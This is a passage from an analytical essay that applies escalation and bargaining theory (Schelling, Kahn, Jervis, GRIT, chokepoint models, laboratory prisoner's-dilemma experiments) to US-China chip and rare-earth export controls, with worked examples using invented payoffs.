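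Schelling also thought that a reply is easier to interpret when it is of the same kind as the provocation. *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a post on the blog Isegoria, reproduces his example from *Arms and Influence*, in which Moscow restricts American diplomats' travel and Washington's first thought is to restrict Soviet diplomats, not to retaliate over fisheries. The United States and China can rarely reply in kind to technology restrictions, because they control different chokepoints. When China answers a chip control by restricting mineral exports, even a proportionate reply extends the dispute to a new area, and the United States has to guess which area comes next.

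### Ladders and dominance

In *On Escalation* (1965), the strategist Herman Kahn arranged the possible steps on a ladder of 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. A Hudson Institute collection of his statements shows that he meant the ladder as a list of options, with many routes between the rungs, and didn't think escalation was inevitable. In a typical confrontation, he wrote, either side could win by increasing its efforts, provided that the other didn't cancel the gain by doing the same. He thought that fear of the other side's reaction, or overreaction, holds states back more than the drawbacks of the step itself.

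A state without that fear may have escalation dominance. War on the Rocks quotes Kahn's definition, a capacity that gives one side "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". With trade restrictions, each side could have the advantage in a different region. Suppose that a cutoff of rare earths stops factories within months, while a cutoff of chipmaking tools does its worst damage over several years. China would then have the advantage in a short confrontation and the United States in a long one. Each could focus on the region that favors it and decide to escalate. Derasat's *Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful* points out that the concept developed in a field that didn't require mathematical precision, which makes it easier for both sides to believe they have escalation dominance.

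Kahn also warned that states can seldom restore a convention once they have broken it. Even if China suspends its ban on gallium exports to the United States, American buyers can no longer assume that it would never impose one.

### Two models that recommend opposite replies

Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) compares two explanations of how conflicts grow. In both, according to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, states adopt dangerous policies because they wrongly expect those policies to make others comply. In the deterrence model, states conciliate an aggressor, which concludes that they are weak and demands more. In the spiral model, a state threatens another that is mainly afraid. The frightened state takes the threat as proof of hostility and arms itself, which alarms the state that made the threat.

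The models therefore imply opposite replies to the same restriction. The table lists invented losses for a government that must choose a reply without knowing which kind of rival it faces.

| Reply | Rival is opportunistic | Rival is afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate in full | −2 | −8 |
| Let it pass | −10 | −1 |
| Retaliate a little and offer assurances | −4 | −3 |

If the government can only retaliate in full or let the move pass, it should retaliate when it puts the chance of an opportunistic rival above 47 percent. If it knew which kind of rival it faced, the mixed reply would never be its best choice, but that reply has the lowest expected loss when the chance of an opportunistic rival is between 25 and 71 percent. Jervis similarly advised governments, which often misjudge their rivals, to look for policies whose consequences are tolerable if the judgement is wrong.

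Some evidence can help a government tell the two situations apart. An opportunistic state tends to raise its demands after a concession and to press hardest when nobody threatens it. A frightened state should be willing to accept limits that make attack harder without weakening its defences, and should put more effort into securing its own supplies than into cutting off its rival's. With technology, these signs are often ambiguous. China would subsidise chip factories whether it feared another cutoff or wanted to dominate the market. In the spiral model, each government makes the other's motives harder to judge by assuming that its own peaceful intentions are obvious, so that only a hostile rival could object to its measures.

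A government may also intend as a punishment what its rival considers a reward, as Jervis writes in *Deterrence and Perception*. Chinese chipmakers, for example, gain customers when Washington keeps American chips out of China.

### Signals of resolve and signals of restraint

The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1997 that a state can make its resolve credible in two ways. It can tie its hands, for instance by making a public commitment that voters will punish it for abandoning, or it can sink costs by spending money it can't recover. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Some acts, such as mobilising troops, do both. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation costs money immediately and also improves a state's chances if it has to fight.

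A law that triggers new controls on a fixed date ties a government's hands, while giving up export sales is a sunk cost. That cost may be too small to show much determination, however. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (Kline and Hwang, 2021) summarises work by Whang and Kim, which found that sanctions cost the state imposing them too little to demonstrate it. Chip controls cost more than many sanctions, but companies bear the loss first, as Nvidia did with the H20.

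A government can't solve the larger problem by imposing restrictions that cost it more, because proving resolve doesn't prove restraint. A government that wants a bargain may accept heavy economic losses to show that it is serious, but a government that simply wants to deny its rival the technology would accept them too. An expensive restriction can therefore convince a rival that the threat is real and also that no concession will end it.

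Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that even plain diplomatic statements can change what a rival believes. Hostile statements are risky because states that feel threatened find new allies, arm or strike first, and this risk makes them informative. An official who talks about keeping China permanently behind may prompt it to look for substitutes before any rule appears.

Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, studied how a state can show that it would honour a deal. It has to make a concession large enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it, but small enough that a trustworthy state would risk it. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to a government that wants a bargain and 2 to one that wants denial, and that each sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will reciprocate. A concession then brings an expected gain of 6 to the first government and 1.2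 to the second, so only the first would make a concession that meant losing between 1.2 and 6. If the chance of reciprocation is only 20 percent, the range falls to between 0.4 and 2, so deeply suspicious rivals can show good faith only through small concessions.

The range also narrows if a government that wants denial can gain by falsely reassuring its rival. If that gain is 8, only a concession that reduces a government's payoff by between 4.8 and 6 works in the 60 percent case. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which a leader planning to invade the West would hardly have done.

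### A licence requirement with an expiry date

Suppose Washington requires a licence for a mid-range chip for twelve months and says it will let the rule lapse if Beijing clears its backlog of rare-earth applications. Beijing thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Washington's real aim is denial.

The expiry date is weak evidence, because a government that wants denial can announce one and renew the rule later. Say that such a government would include a date half the time, and a government that wants a bargain 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, Beijing's suspicion falls to

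(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.59

Over the following months Beijing can watch whether ordinary commercial buyers get their licences. Suppose a government that wants a bargain approves them 80 percent of the time, and one that wants denial 30 percent of the time. Approvals then cut Beijing's suspicion that Washington wants denial to 35 percent, and refusals raise it to 84 percent. If the licences arrive and Beijing clears its backlog, a bargaining government would let the rule lapse on its expiry date nine times in ten, and a denying government one time in ten. A lapse would then cut the suspicion to 6 percent, while a renewal would raise it to 83 percent, higher than at the start.

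Most of the reassurance therefore comes only when the restrictions lapse, but Beijing has to decide whether to develop substitutes at the start, when it still thinks denial is the more likely motive. Once Beijing has paid for a new chip factory, it has little reason to abandon the plant because an American rule has lapsed. Washington could provide some of the reassurance earlier by issuing licences quickly and publishing how many it has issued.

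Beijing will probably see both resolve and restraint in a rule if the demand is specific, Beijing can comply within the year, and the rule ends automatically. The Affiliates Rule's restrictions, by contrast, return unless BIS acts, which keeps up the pressure but reassures a suspicious rival less.

The same licence requirement looks weak if Beijing ignores the demand and the rule lapses anyway, or if its short duration seems to be a favour to American chip companies. It looks like the start of a ban if Washington has tightened earlier rules step by step. Schelling traced such "salami tactics" to the child who, told not to go in the water, dips his feet in, then stands up, then wades, with no single step worth a fight. A rival that has seen this before will respond to the direction of the steps and largely ignore the size of the latest one.

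### Osgood's GRIT

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to run the process in reverse. His *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. In outline, a government should:

1. Announce a general policy of reducing tension.
2. Announce a small first concession with a date, and invite the rival to reciprocate without making that a condition.
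3. Carry it out on time, in a form the rival can check.
4. Make further small concessions for a while, even if the rival does nothing.
5. Keep the ability to retaliate, and meet any attempt at exploitation with a reply just large enough to restore the previous position.
6. Make larger concessions as the rival reciprocates.

If two governments were already retaliating against each other, tit-for-tat would keep them retaliating. GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension reduction) gives one of them a way to start de-escalating, by announcing a concession in advance and then making it. The announcement makes it harder for the other government to dismiss the concession as an accident or a trick.

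The sociologist Amitai Etzioni saw something like GRIT in the events of 1963. President Kennedy announced in June that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev soon said that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers, and by August the two countries had signed a partial test ban. But the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both the year before, and they might have come to terms anyway. Psychologists have since tested GRIT in laboratory games.

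A government must be able to take back any concession it makes on export controls. That rules out large chip deliveries, so Washington might begin by allowing repairs to machines already in China, or the rental of computing time. Beijing could issue general licences for small quantities of rare earths and publish how many it grants.

### The case against gradual pressure

Critics of graduated pressure usually cite Vietnam. From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, adding targets in stages and sometimes pausing to invite talks. North Vietnam used the time to disperse its fuel stores, repair its roads and build air defences with Soviet and Chinese help. Many American commanders argued that a sudden, heavy campaign would have worked, and that Hanoi took the restraint for weakness. Some also disliked the underlying idea. *Coercion Theory* (2020)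 notes that military professionals tend to resist Schelling's picture of violence as communication.

The political scientist Robert Pape replied that a faster campaign would have failed as well, because North Vietnam was a farming country supporting a guerrilla war that needed few supplies. A heavier campaign might also have brought China into the war, as had happened in Korea. Wallace Thies, who compared American plans with what Hanoi saw, found that Washington never managed to coordinate its bombing with its diplomacy, so the intended signals often didn't reach Hanoi.

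The bombing campaign was badly designed by Schelling's own rules. He wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that a state can't usefully bomb for six weeks and promise to stop once the guerrillas have been quiet for six months. He added that bombing made compliance more humiliating for Hanoi, and so harder. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over both Cuba and Vietnam because he saw them through microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War.

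These replies rebut the claim that gradual pressure always fails, but the point about time also applies to technology. A government that tightens chip controls a little each year gives its rival warning, and the rival can stockpile chips and train engineers. A sudden ban prevents some of the stockpiling, but it leaves the government with nothing further to threaten and little to offer, so it suits denial much better than coercion. Vietnam is a poor guide in another respect, since North Vietnam couldn't bomb the United States in return, whereas China can retaliate.

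### The technology security dilemma

Lim and Ferguson, in *Conscious Decoupling*, apply the spiral model to the events of 2018 and 2019. In a security dilemma, one state's attempt to protect itself makes another less secure. China imported about 90 percent of the advanced chips it needed and tried to reduce that dependence through subsidies, foreign acquisitions and, allegedly, industrial espionage. Washington saw this as a threat to its security, so it blocked acquisitions and cut Chinese firms off from American suppliers. Beijing then worked harder at self-sufficiency, which added to American concerns.

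To break the cycle, Lim and Ferguson suggest that Washington could bind itself to rules on market intervention, with outside countries monitoring it, and that Beijing could limit its influence over companies such as Huawei. They concede that neither is very realistic. They also say that decoupling might eventually calm both sides, because a country that no longer depends on its rival's chips has less to fear from a cutoff, although both sides would have to give up the trade.

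*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) examines why reassurance is so hard with AI. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or help design a missile. Kot argues that a foreign government's fears also depend on how far the state controls private companies and how closely civilian and military industry work together. From the 1990s, the United States approved many exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly strengthen China's military. As the Chinese government drew companies and the armed forces closer together, American officials lost confidence in that distinction and moved to restrictions on the whole country.

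Rules that cover a whole country, like those of October 2022, can look like either a military precaution or an attempt to block China's economic rise. Kot's evidence comes from a single case, and Washington might have tightened its controls simply because China was catching up. Either way, the line between civilian and military use would have been the natural equivalent of Schelling's river, but neither government can rely on it.

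### An escalation ladder for AI

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to adapt nuclear deterrence directly to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state tries to build AI far beyond human ability, its rivals will sabotage the project before it can give that state lasting dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Their escalation ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, then to threats against other assets. They want states to make the ladder clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities.

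Jason Ross Arnold has objected that rivals may not be able to see when a project becomes dangerous, since a breakthrough in algorithms needn't require a larger data centre. In Schelling's terms, the escalation ladder lacks a conspicuous threshold. Nobody knows which training run would justify an attack, so a nervous state might strike too early and a bold one might expect to go a little further without being attacked. Other critics doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state, and fear that bombing a nuclear power's data centres would start a war.

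Chip restrictions are milder than any of these steps and might make them unnecessary by slowing a rival down. But the restrictions might also make such steps more tempting, because a state that can't buy the chips it needs to catch up has less to lose from attacking the leader's data centres and more reason to do it soon.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

A mineral cutoff may do no visible harm until stocks run out, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and does its damage immediately. The delay leaves time for talks. In the extracts on Isegoria, Schelling argues that even in a nuclear war, leaders who were losing one city a week couldn't ignore the chance of stopping it. But slow damage also lets a government impose several restrictions before it feels the effects of its rival's first reply, and it may take the delay as a sign that the rival has no good answer.

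Chip controls also differ from nuclear weapons in that they work through private companies with their own interests, whereas governments keep nuclear weapons under central command. As a result, neither government can fully control the signals it sends. Nvidia slowed a chip's data link to stay within the 2022 rule and protect its sales, which undercut Washington's signal. Chinese customers who switch to Huawei after a scare may be protecting their business, but Washington may still see the switch as a state campaign.

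Time also affects nuclear weapons and chokepoints differently. Each year without a nuclear attack has strengthened the expectation that nobody will launch one, and an unused warhead still threatens as much as before. The United States and China have both already used their chokepoints, and each use gives the other side and its companies a reason to find another supplier.

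## Models of chokepoints: why using leverage can wear it out

A state that controls a chokepoint has leverage, meaning it can win concessions by withholding a good or threatening to. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the founding 1945 book on the subject after watching Nazi Germany put economic pressure on its neighbours. He advised small countries not to do too much of their trade with any one great power. Economists largely neglected the topic until recently, when several began to model how much leverage a chokepoint gives and how using it drives buyers elsewhere.

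### Weaponized interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named the modern form of the practice weaponized interdependence. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain the most by joining where many others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut a rival out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

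This works only if users have no easy way around the hub. The state also needs legal authority over the companies that run the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that can use that authority. Farrell and Newman's main cases were SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment messages, and the internet. The United States had authority over the big American internet companies and used it to collect intelligence, but its domestic institutions gave it few ways to cut other countries off. Similarly, China dominated rare earths long before its 2020 export control law gave officials a precise way to exploit that position.

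A state can sometimes exert leverage through another state's authority. Maggiori and Schreger point out that the United States can pressure either ASML or the Dutch government over the company's lithography machines.

Farrell and Newman's theory explains who has leverage better than it explains what happens to that leverage. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) objects that the theory derives a target's response from its place in the network and leaves out its domestic politics.

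### The most a state can demand

Economists call the state that makes a threat the sender and the state or company it threatens the target. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, start from the fact that a target will refuse any demand that costs it more than the punishment would. Let V be what the target earns with full access to the sender's goods, and V₀ what it earns after a cutoff, once it has found the best substitutes it can. The largest demand the sender can make is then

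D = V − V₀

The sender can increase D by making its own goods more attractive or the alternatives worse. It therefore has a reason to keep its prices low, which discourages competitors abroad. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) suggests that this may be one reason for China to subsidise its exports. By the same logic, selling China mid-range AI chips could preserve American leverage by taking customers from Chinese chipmakers.

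Leverage rises steeply as the sender approaches complete control. In the same paper, if the sender provides a share s of the target's imports of some good and withholds it, the price of the imported supply rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily buyers can replace one country's version with another's. If σ is 2, a sender with 95 percent of the supply can multiply the price by 20, and one with 85 percent by less than 7. An alternative supplier with a tenth of the market therefore removes about two-thirds of the multiple. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries can gain a lot of security from a little diversification, which also means that a near-monopolist has most to fear from its first small competitor.

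Using 2019 data, they estimate that nearly all of China's power comes from manufacturing, while financial services are an important source of American power. Their categories are broad, however, and they acknowledge that China may control much larger shares of narrower goods such as rare earths.

In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), the same three economists show that a sender also gains power by threatening to cut off several kinds of trade at once if the target defies it on any one matter. But combining threats this way spreads a dispute into new areas, which Schelling thought made replies harder to interpret.

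A cutoff usually hurts the sender too, so the target may doubt that it will happen. Clayton and colleagues note that a sender dealing with many countries may carry out a threat against one, despite the harm to itself, to convince the others that its threats are real. The United States and China both deal with many countries, so either might keep a restriction in place even if it was failing against its rival. The formula also leaves out how a concession today would weaken the target in later disputes. The political scientist Daniel Drezner considered this effect central to sanctions between adversaries.

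### Why targets insure themselves

Targets can anticipate the sender's demands. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, governments first decide how far to rely on the sender and how much to support their own industries. The sender then makes its demands, and each target accepts or refuses.

Suppose a country earns 100 a year using a foreign input and would earn 60 without it, because its own industry has shrunk. The sender can demand 40, which leaves the country with 60. If the country had barred the input at the start and built up its own industry, it would earn 75. A far-sighted government therefore bars the input. The sender then collects nothing, and the two countries together earn 25 a year less than they would have with the input.

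These numbers are invented, but they follow the logic of the paper's basic model, in which every country withdraws completely from the sender's financial system and the sender loses all its power. One country's withdrawal also makes the system less useful to the rest, which encourages them to leave too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

The sender can do better by limiting itself. If it could bind itself to take no more than 15, the country would keep 85 and go on buying, and the sender would get 15 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues see international organisations such as the World Trade Organization partly as a way for a dominant state to reassure its customers. A government's freedom to tighten export controls at will can thus reduce its leverage, because buyers prepare for the harshest controls it might impose.

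Countries withdraw completely only if the sender takes everything it can. In the more general version of the model, they withdraw only partly. The model also has a single dominant state, so nobody can retaliate. Everyone knows the payoffs, so targets always comply and no cutoff takes place. The model therefore shows how the expectation of coercion can destroy trade, but not how one cutoff would lead to another.

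Companies won't provide enough of this insurance by themselves. Kooi (2024) explains in *Power and Resilience* that being able to withstand a conflict improves a country's bargaining position, and that individual firms ignore this benefit when they choose suppliers. A Chinese internet company that buys Nvidia chips because they are better doesn't consider the leverage this gives Washington. Beijing therefore has a reason to push companies toward domestic chips that they wouldn't choose on their own.

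How much insurance is worth buying depends on how strongly the two countries disagree. In *Strategic Resilience*, Becko and O'Connor study a small country whose larger partner uses trade taxes to win concessions on other matters. If the two disagree moderately, the small country subsidises industries that would be useful if trade stopped. If they disagree somewhat more, it adds subsidies that are economically costly but prevent coercion. If they agree or disagree very strongly, its subsidies serve only to improve the prices at which it trades. Insurance therefore doesn't simply rise with hostility, although this result is for a small country and may not apply to China.

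### The rare-earth game

China imposed licensing on seven rare earths in April 2025, then let exports flow more freely within months. *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* (Nguemgaing, Kannan and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the think tank Resources for the Future, explains why using a game between China and the rest of the world. China can export as usual or restrict exports. Importers can keep relying on China or invest in their own mines, refineries and magnet factories. The brief describes the outcomes in words. The payoffs in the table are invented to illustrate them, with China's listed first.

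| | Importers wait | Importers invest |
|---|---|---|
| **China exports** | 10, 10 | 6, 7 |
| **China restricts** | 12, 3 | 4, 5 |

If China restricts exports and importers wait, China sells less but earns more, because buyers have few substitutes and the price rises sharply. If importers invest, they pay for new plants and China loses market share. Restricting exports then hurts China further, because it sells less and can no longer charge a high price.

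Nguemgaing and colleagues conclude that a single round has only one stable outcome, in which China exports and importers wait. That is correct if importers can respond to a restriction before the round ends, because China then gets a payoff of 10 from exporting and 4 from restricting. If they can't respond in time, restricting gives China 12, so it restricts. If both sides must choose at the same time, no outcome is stable, because one side always wants to change its move. A refinery takes years to build, so China should be able to profit from a restriction that lasts only a few months.

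Temporary restrictions are attractive because a restriction takes effect quickly and the response to it is slow. According to Nguemgaing and colleagues, a restriction that lasts several years keeps prices high enough to pay for new capacity elsewhere, and leaves China with competitors and idle plants. A short, mild restriction still applies pressure by causing alarm and production delays. But investors doubt that prices will stay high, and many of their projects slow down or stop when China relents, so China keeps most of its market.

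The tactic becomes less effective with repetition, because importers who expect another restriction may invest whatever it costs. Governments can also defeat it by taking on the investors' risk. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense put $400 million into the magnet producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for ten years, about $50 above the market price. China can't stop that project by letting prices fall, but the protection may cost American taxpayers a lot.

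Nguemgaing and colleagues treat China's quick easing of its controls in 2025 as support for their model. But the easing was part of a deal with Washington, so China may have acted because it got something it wanted rather than because it feared new competitors.

### How hard to press

A sender that wants to impose the greatest total cost has to balance the severity of a restriction against how long it will hurt. Suppose that country A supplies country B with a mineral, and that a complete cutoff would cost B $10 billion a year. B is developing a substitute, which will be ready in ten years if A restricts nothing and in two years if A stops all exports. Between these extremes, each extra tenth of the supply that A withholds brings the substitute forward by 0.8 years. If A withholds a share r, the total cost to B in billions of dollars is

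L = 10r × (10 − 8r)

The table gives the results for several levels, all with invented numbers.

| Share withheld | Cost to B per year | Years until substitute | Total cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2.5 billion | 8 | $20 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion | 6 | $30 billion |
| 62.5% | $6.25 billion | 5 | $31.25 billion |
| 75% | $7.5 billion | 4 | $30 billion |
| 100% | $10 billion | 2 | $20 billion |

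Total damage peaks when A withholds 62.5 percent of the supply. A complete ban does no more total damage than withholding a quarter of it, because the damage ends much sooner.

A may be able to get what it wants by threatening a complete ban, without imposing any of these costs. Until the substitute is ready, B should be willing to concede up to about $20 billion to avoid the ban. The threat doesn't use up any of A's leverage unless it leads B to speed up work on the substitute.

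Short bans use up more of A's leverage than they seem to. During a six-month complete ban, B gets a quarter of the way to its substitute. If A then lifts the ban and B returns to its old pace, the remaining three-quarters takes 7.5 years, and the substitute arrives in year 8 instead of year 10. A has given up two years of leverage to do $5 billion of damage. If B instead expects another ban and keeps working as fast as it would under a 50 percent restriction, the substitute arrives in year 5. Suspending a restriction therefore preserves leverage only to the extent that buyers believe the suspension will last.

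The best level also depends on what alarms B. Suppose that even the slightest restriction leads B to finish its substitute in four years, and that harsher restrictions gradually shorten this to two. The total cost becomes 10r × (4 − 2r), which rises all the way to a complete ban, so if A restricts at all, it should restrict everything. Graduated steps make sense for a sender only if buyers respond to a restriction's severity, not just its existence.

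### Use it or save it

Now suppose that B will have its substitute within three years, whatever A does. Holding back no longer delays the substitute much, and the most damaging level rises from 62.5 to 87.5 percent. If B will have the substitute within two years, A does the most damage by banning all exports immediately. A state whose leverage is about to expire therefore has reason to use it harshly as well as early.

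By contrast, leverage that lasts until a state uses it favours threats, brief restrictions and suspensions, which remind buyers that they could be cut off but give them some reason to keep buying.

A government's choice between these policies depends on what it believes about its rival's progress. A Chinese company that announces a chipmaking breakthrough may weaken the American case for restraint, even if the breakthrough turns out to be years from mass production. China has a similar reason to worry when Western governments announce new refineries. Each side would be safer if it built substitutes quietly, but companies need publicity to attract investors and politicians want credit.

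### Chokepoints on both sides

When each state controls something the other needs, fear of retaliation can restrain both. Suppose Washington would gain 6 from cutting off chipmaking tools but lose 10 if Beijing replied by cutting off minerals. Washington holds back. If it then builds a stockpile that reduces the loss to 4, cutting off the tools becomes worthwhile. Beijing can see the stockpile growing and knows that a mineral cutoff will do less than half as much damage later as it would today. Beijing therefore has a reason to move first, even if Washington wanted the stockpile only for protection.

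Reducing dependence can also make a rivalry safer. ESSEC Knowledge's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest* describes a model by Besancenot and Vranceanu in which a state that trades heavily with an attacker can't credibly threaten to resist, because resisting would cost it too much. If the state gives up some of that trade beforehand, its threat becomes credible and may deter the attacker. When both sides know the payoffs, this works only at intermediate levels of integration.

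The same stockpile can therefore make a state's threat to retaliate more credible and reduce the harm it would suffer from striking first. Its effect depends on whether the rival expects retaliation or a first strike, and the rival is most tempted to act while the stockpile is still small. Both governments could reduce that temptation by building reserves gradually, although neither can easily check what the other has stored.

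### Controls and investment as a feedback loop

US chip controls and Chinese investment affect each other repeatedly, so a model's predictions depend heavily on how it treats the target's response. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, targets invest once, in advance, and can't change course, so leverage can disappear before the sender uses it. In the rare-earth game, importers invest after a restriction and can stop when it ends, which is why short restrictions work so well in that model. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* models how outside pressure works through a target's domestic politics, and how that changes once the target reacts. Before a cutoff, for example, Chinese companies that want American chips might urge Beijing to compromise, but they might lose interest once they have switched to Huawei.

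The sender's reaction matters just as much. Suppose each 10 points of American tightening raises China's domestic chip supply by 4 points. If Washington pursues denial, it may respond by restricting more tools and parts, say by 5 points for every 10-point rise in Chinese supply. An initial tightening of 10 points then leads to another 2, then 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. If Washington cares more about keeping Chinese customers, it may instead loosen at the same rate, and its restrictions settle at about 8.3 points.

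The second calculation assumes that Chinese supply falls again when Washington loosens restrictions. If the new factories stay open instead, restrictions settle at 8, but Chinese supply remains 4 points higher. Each round of tightening and loosening could then add to China's capacity, even if American policy always returned to the same level.

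## Laboratory games and policy simulations

The models described so far assume a rule for how each side responds to the other. In laboratory games, experimenters can observe how people actually respond, and can set the payoffs and the error rate. However, the subjects are mostly students who play for small sums and play out a whole conflict in minutes. Policy simulations can use people who have worked in government, but organisers can run only a few simulations, which makes it hard to tell what caused the result.

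### Playing with errors

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma at a Harvard laboratory. In each round, a player could cooperate, losing 2 points to give the partner a larger benefit, or defect, which changed neither player's score. After every round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so a game lasted about eight rounds on average. Players then changed partners.

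In the main version, the computer reversed one in eight intended moves. Players knew this rate and saw when the computer had reversed their own move, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

The table shows results from the last four games of each session, when players had some practice. The last three columns give each strategy's expected points per game against the mix of strategies people used. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row.

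| Benefit to partner | Rounds in which players cooperated | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 points | 49% | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 5 points | 61% | 11.3 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| 8 points | 59% | 21.0 | 29.0 | 29.7 |

With a benefit of 3 points, the game has no cooperative equilibrium, and always defecting earned the most. With a benefit of 8, tit-for-two-tats earned the most of any strategy that people used, but only 2 percent more than tit-for-tat. Always defecting earned 29 percent less. Whether a player was willing to cooperate at all therefore mattered much more than how many defections they let pass. Tit-for-tat probably did so well because most of its partners were patient and didn't retaliate against its mistakes.

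In the three versions with higher benefits, players kept cooperating about two-thirds of the time after a partner's first defection. Many explained afterwards that they had assumed it was an error. In a version with a benefit of 8 and no errors, players kept cooperating only 42 percent of the time. After they had retaliated, players returned to cooperation in only 18 to 33 percent of cases.

Errors also changed which strategies people chose. Fudenberg and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments that did not include errors, including one by the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, and found that tit-for-tat was the most common cooperative strategy in all but one version. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2018 survey of such experiments found that most people play tit-for-tat, always defect, or cooperate until the first defection and then always defect. In the noisy game with a benefit of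 8, only about 7 percent of players used tit-for-tat, while 63 percent used strategies that let at least one defection go unpunished.

People coped well with moderate noise. When the computer reversed one move in sixteen, they cooperated 82 percent of the time, about as often as with no errors (78 percent). At one in eight, cooperation fell to 59 percent. Two tit-for-tat players would eventually have fallen to 50 percent at either error rate, so these players seem to have avoided most of the damage by being patient.

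Patience may be riskier between governments than in the laboratory. A player who defected in the first round and then switched to tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than anyone did, but nobody seems to have discovered this. Players spent an average of 1.3 seconds on each decision. A ministry that spends years studying a rival would be more likely to notice that the first hostile move always goes unpunished.

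Governments also don't know the error rate, whereas the students knew that the computer would reverse one move in eight.

One result seems more likely to carry over. Sixteen percent of players defected in more than 85 percent of their rounds when the benefit was 8, although this earned them low payoffs. Because they rarely cooperated, they had little chance to learn that others would reciprocate. A government that is sure its rival wants only to harm it could make the same mistake.

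Colin Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in 2016. This is the only replication attempt listed in FORRT's database entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

*Trade Wars as Strategic Games* (Corbett, 2026), a student thesis at Comillas University in Madrid, reports a smaller experiment in which participants made repeated trade decisions as imaginary countries. They cooperated in 48.7 percent of decisions and tended to reciprocate their partners' choices. Cooperation fell toward the end of the game, as theory predicts, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. The result suggests that a trade setting doesn't by itself stop people from cooperating, but it provides little evidence about governments that face elections and lobbies.

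### Honest matching can overshoot

In these games a player could only cooperate or defect. When people can choose how hard to hit back, they may unintentionally use more force than they received. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) tested this with six pairs of volunteers. A machine first pressed on one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25-gram object. The two then took turns pressing on each other's fingers. The experimenters told each of them to apply exactly the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

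The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38 percent a turn. After eight turns it had increased by 3.2 newtons, to more than ten times its starting level. In the Richardson equations, both slopes were about 1.38, so their product was 1.9 and the force nearly doubled with each full exchange. To stop the escalation, both people would have had to aim for about 72 percent of the force they felt.

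Shergill and colleagues then tested 12 more people one at a time to find the cause. Participants pressed too hard when they reproduced a force from the machine by pressing on their own finger, but they were much more accurate when they controlled the machine with a joystick. The brain predicts the effects of the body's own movements and dampens the sensation, so a force feels about half as strong when people produce it themselves.

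Governments have no such reflex. They act through agencies and rules, so they are more like the people who used joysticks, who mostly avoided the error. Still, the experiment shows that an exchange can escalate quickly even when both sides are sincerely trying to match each other. A government could make a similar mistake for other reasons, for instance because it hears its own companies' complaints about the rival's controls but not the rival companies' complaints about the controls it has imposed.

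### Does it help to announce a concession?

In 1968, the psychologists Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published one of the first tests of GRIT, Osgood's scheme of small announced concessions. Students played a game modelled on an arms race, in which they could convert missiles into factories. Each student's opponent followed a plan set by the experimenters, either matching the student's moves or disarming a little further. Some students also received honest notice of the opponent's next move. Disarming further drew slightly more cooperation than matching.

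Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues ran a long series of similar games in the 1970s and 1980s. They found that announcing a cooperative intention increased cooperation, and that repeated conciliatory acts built trust. This supports Osgood's advice to announce a concession before making it.

However, the experimenters could make sure that the opponent kept its word. A student who doubted the first announcement could see it come true a minute later, and see the same happen in the next round. Governments get far fewer chances to see a rival keep its promises, and an election or an unrelated dispute can interfere before the promised date. The experiments are therefore better evidence that keeping promises builds trust than that a government can get a rival to believe its first promise.

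### A bargaining model of trade war

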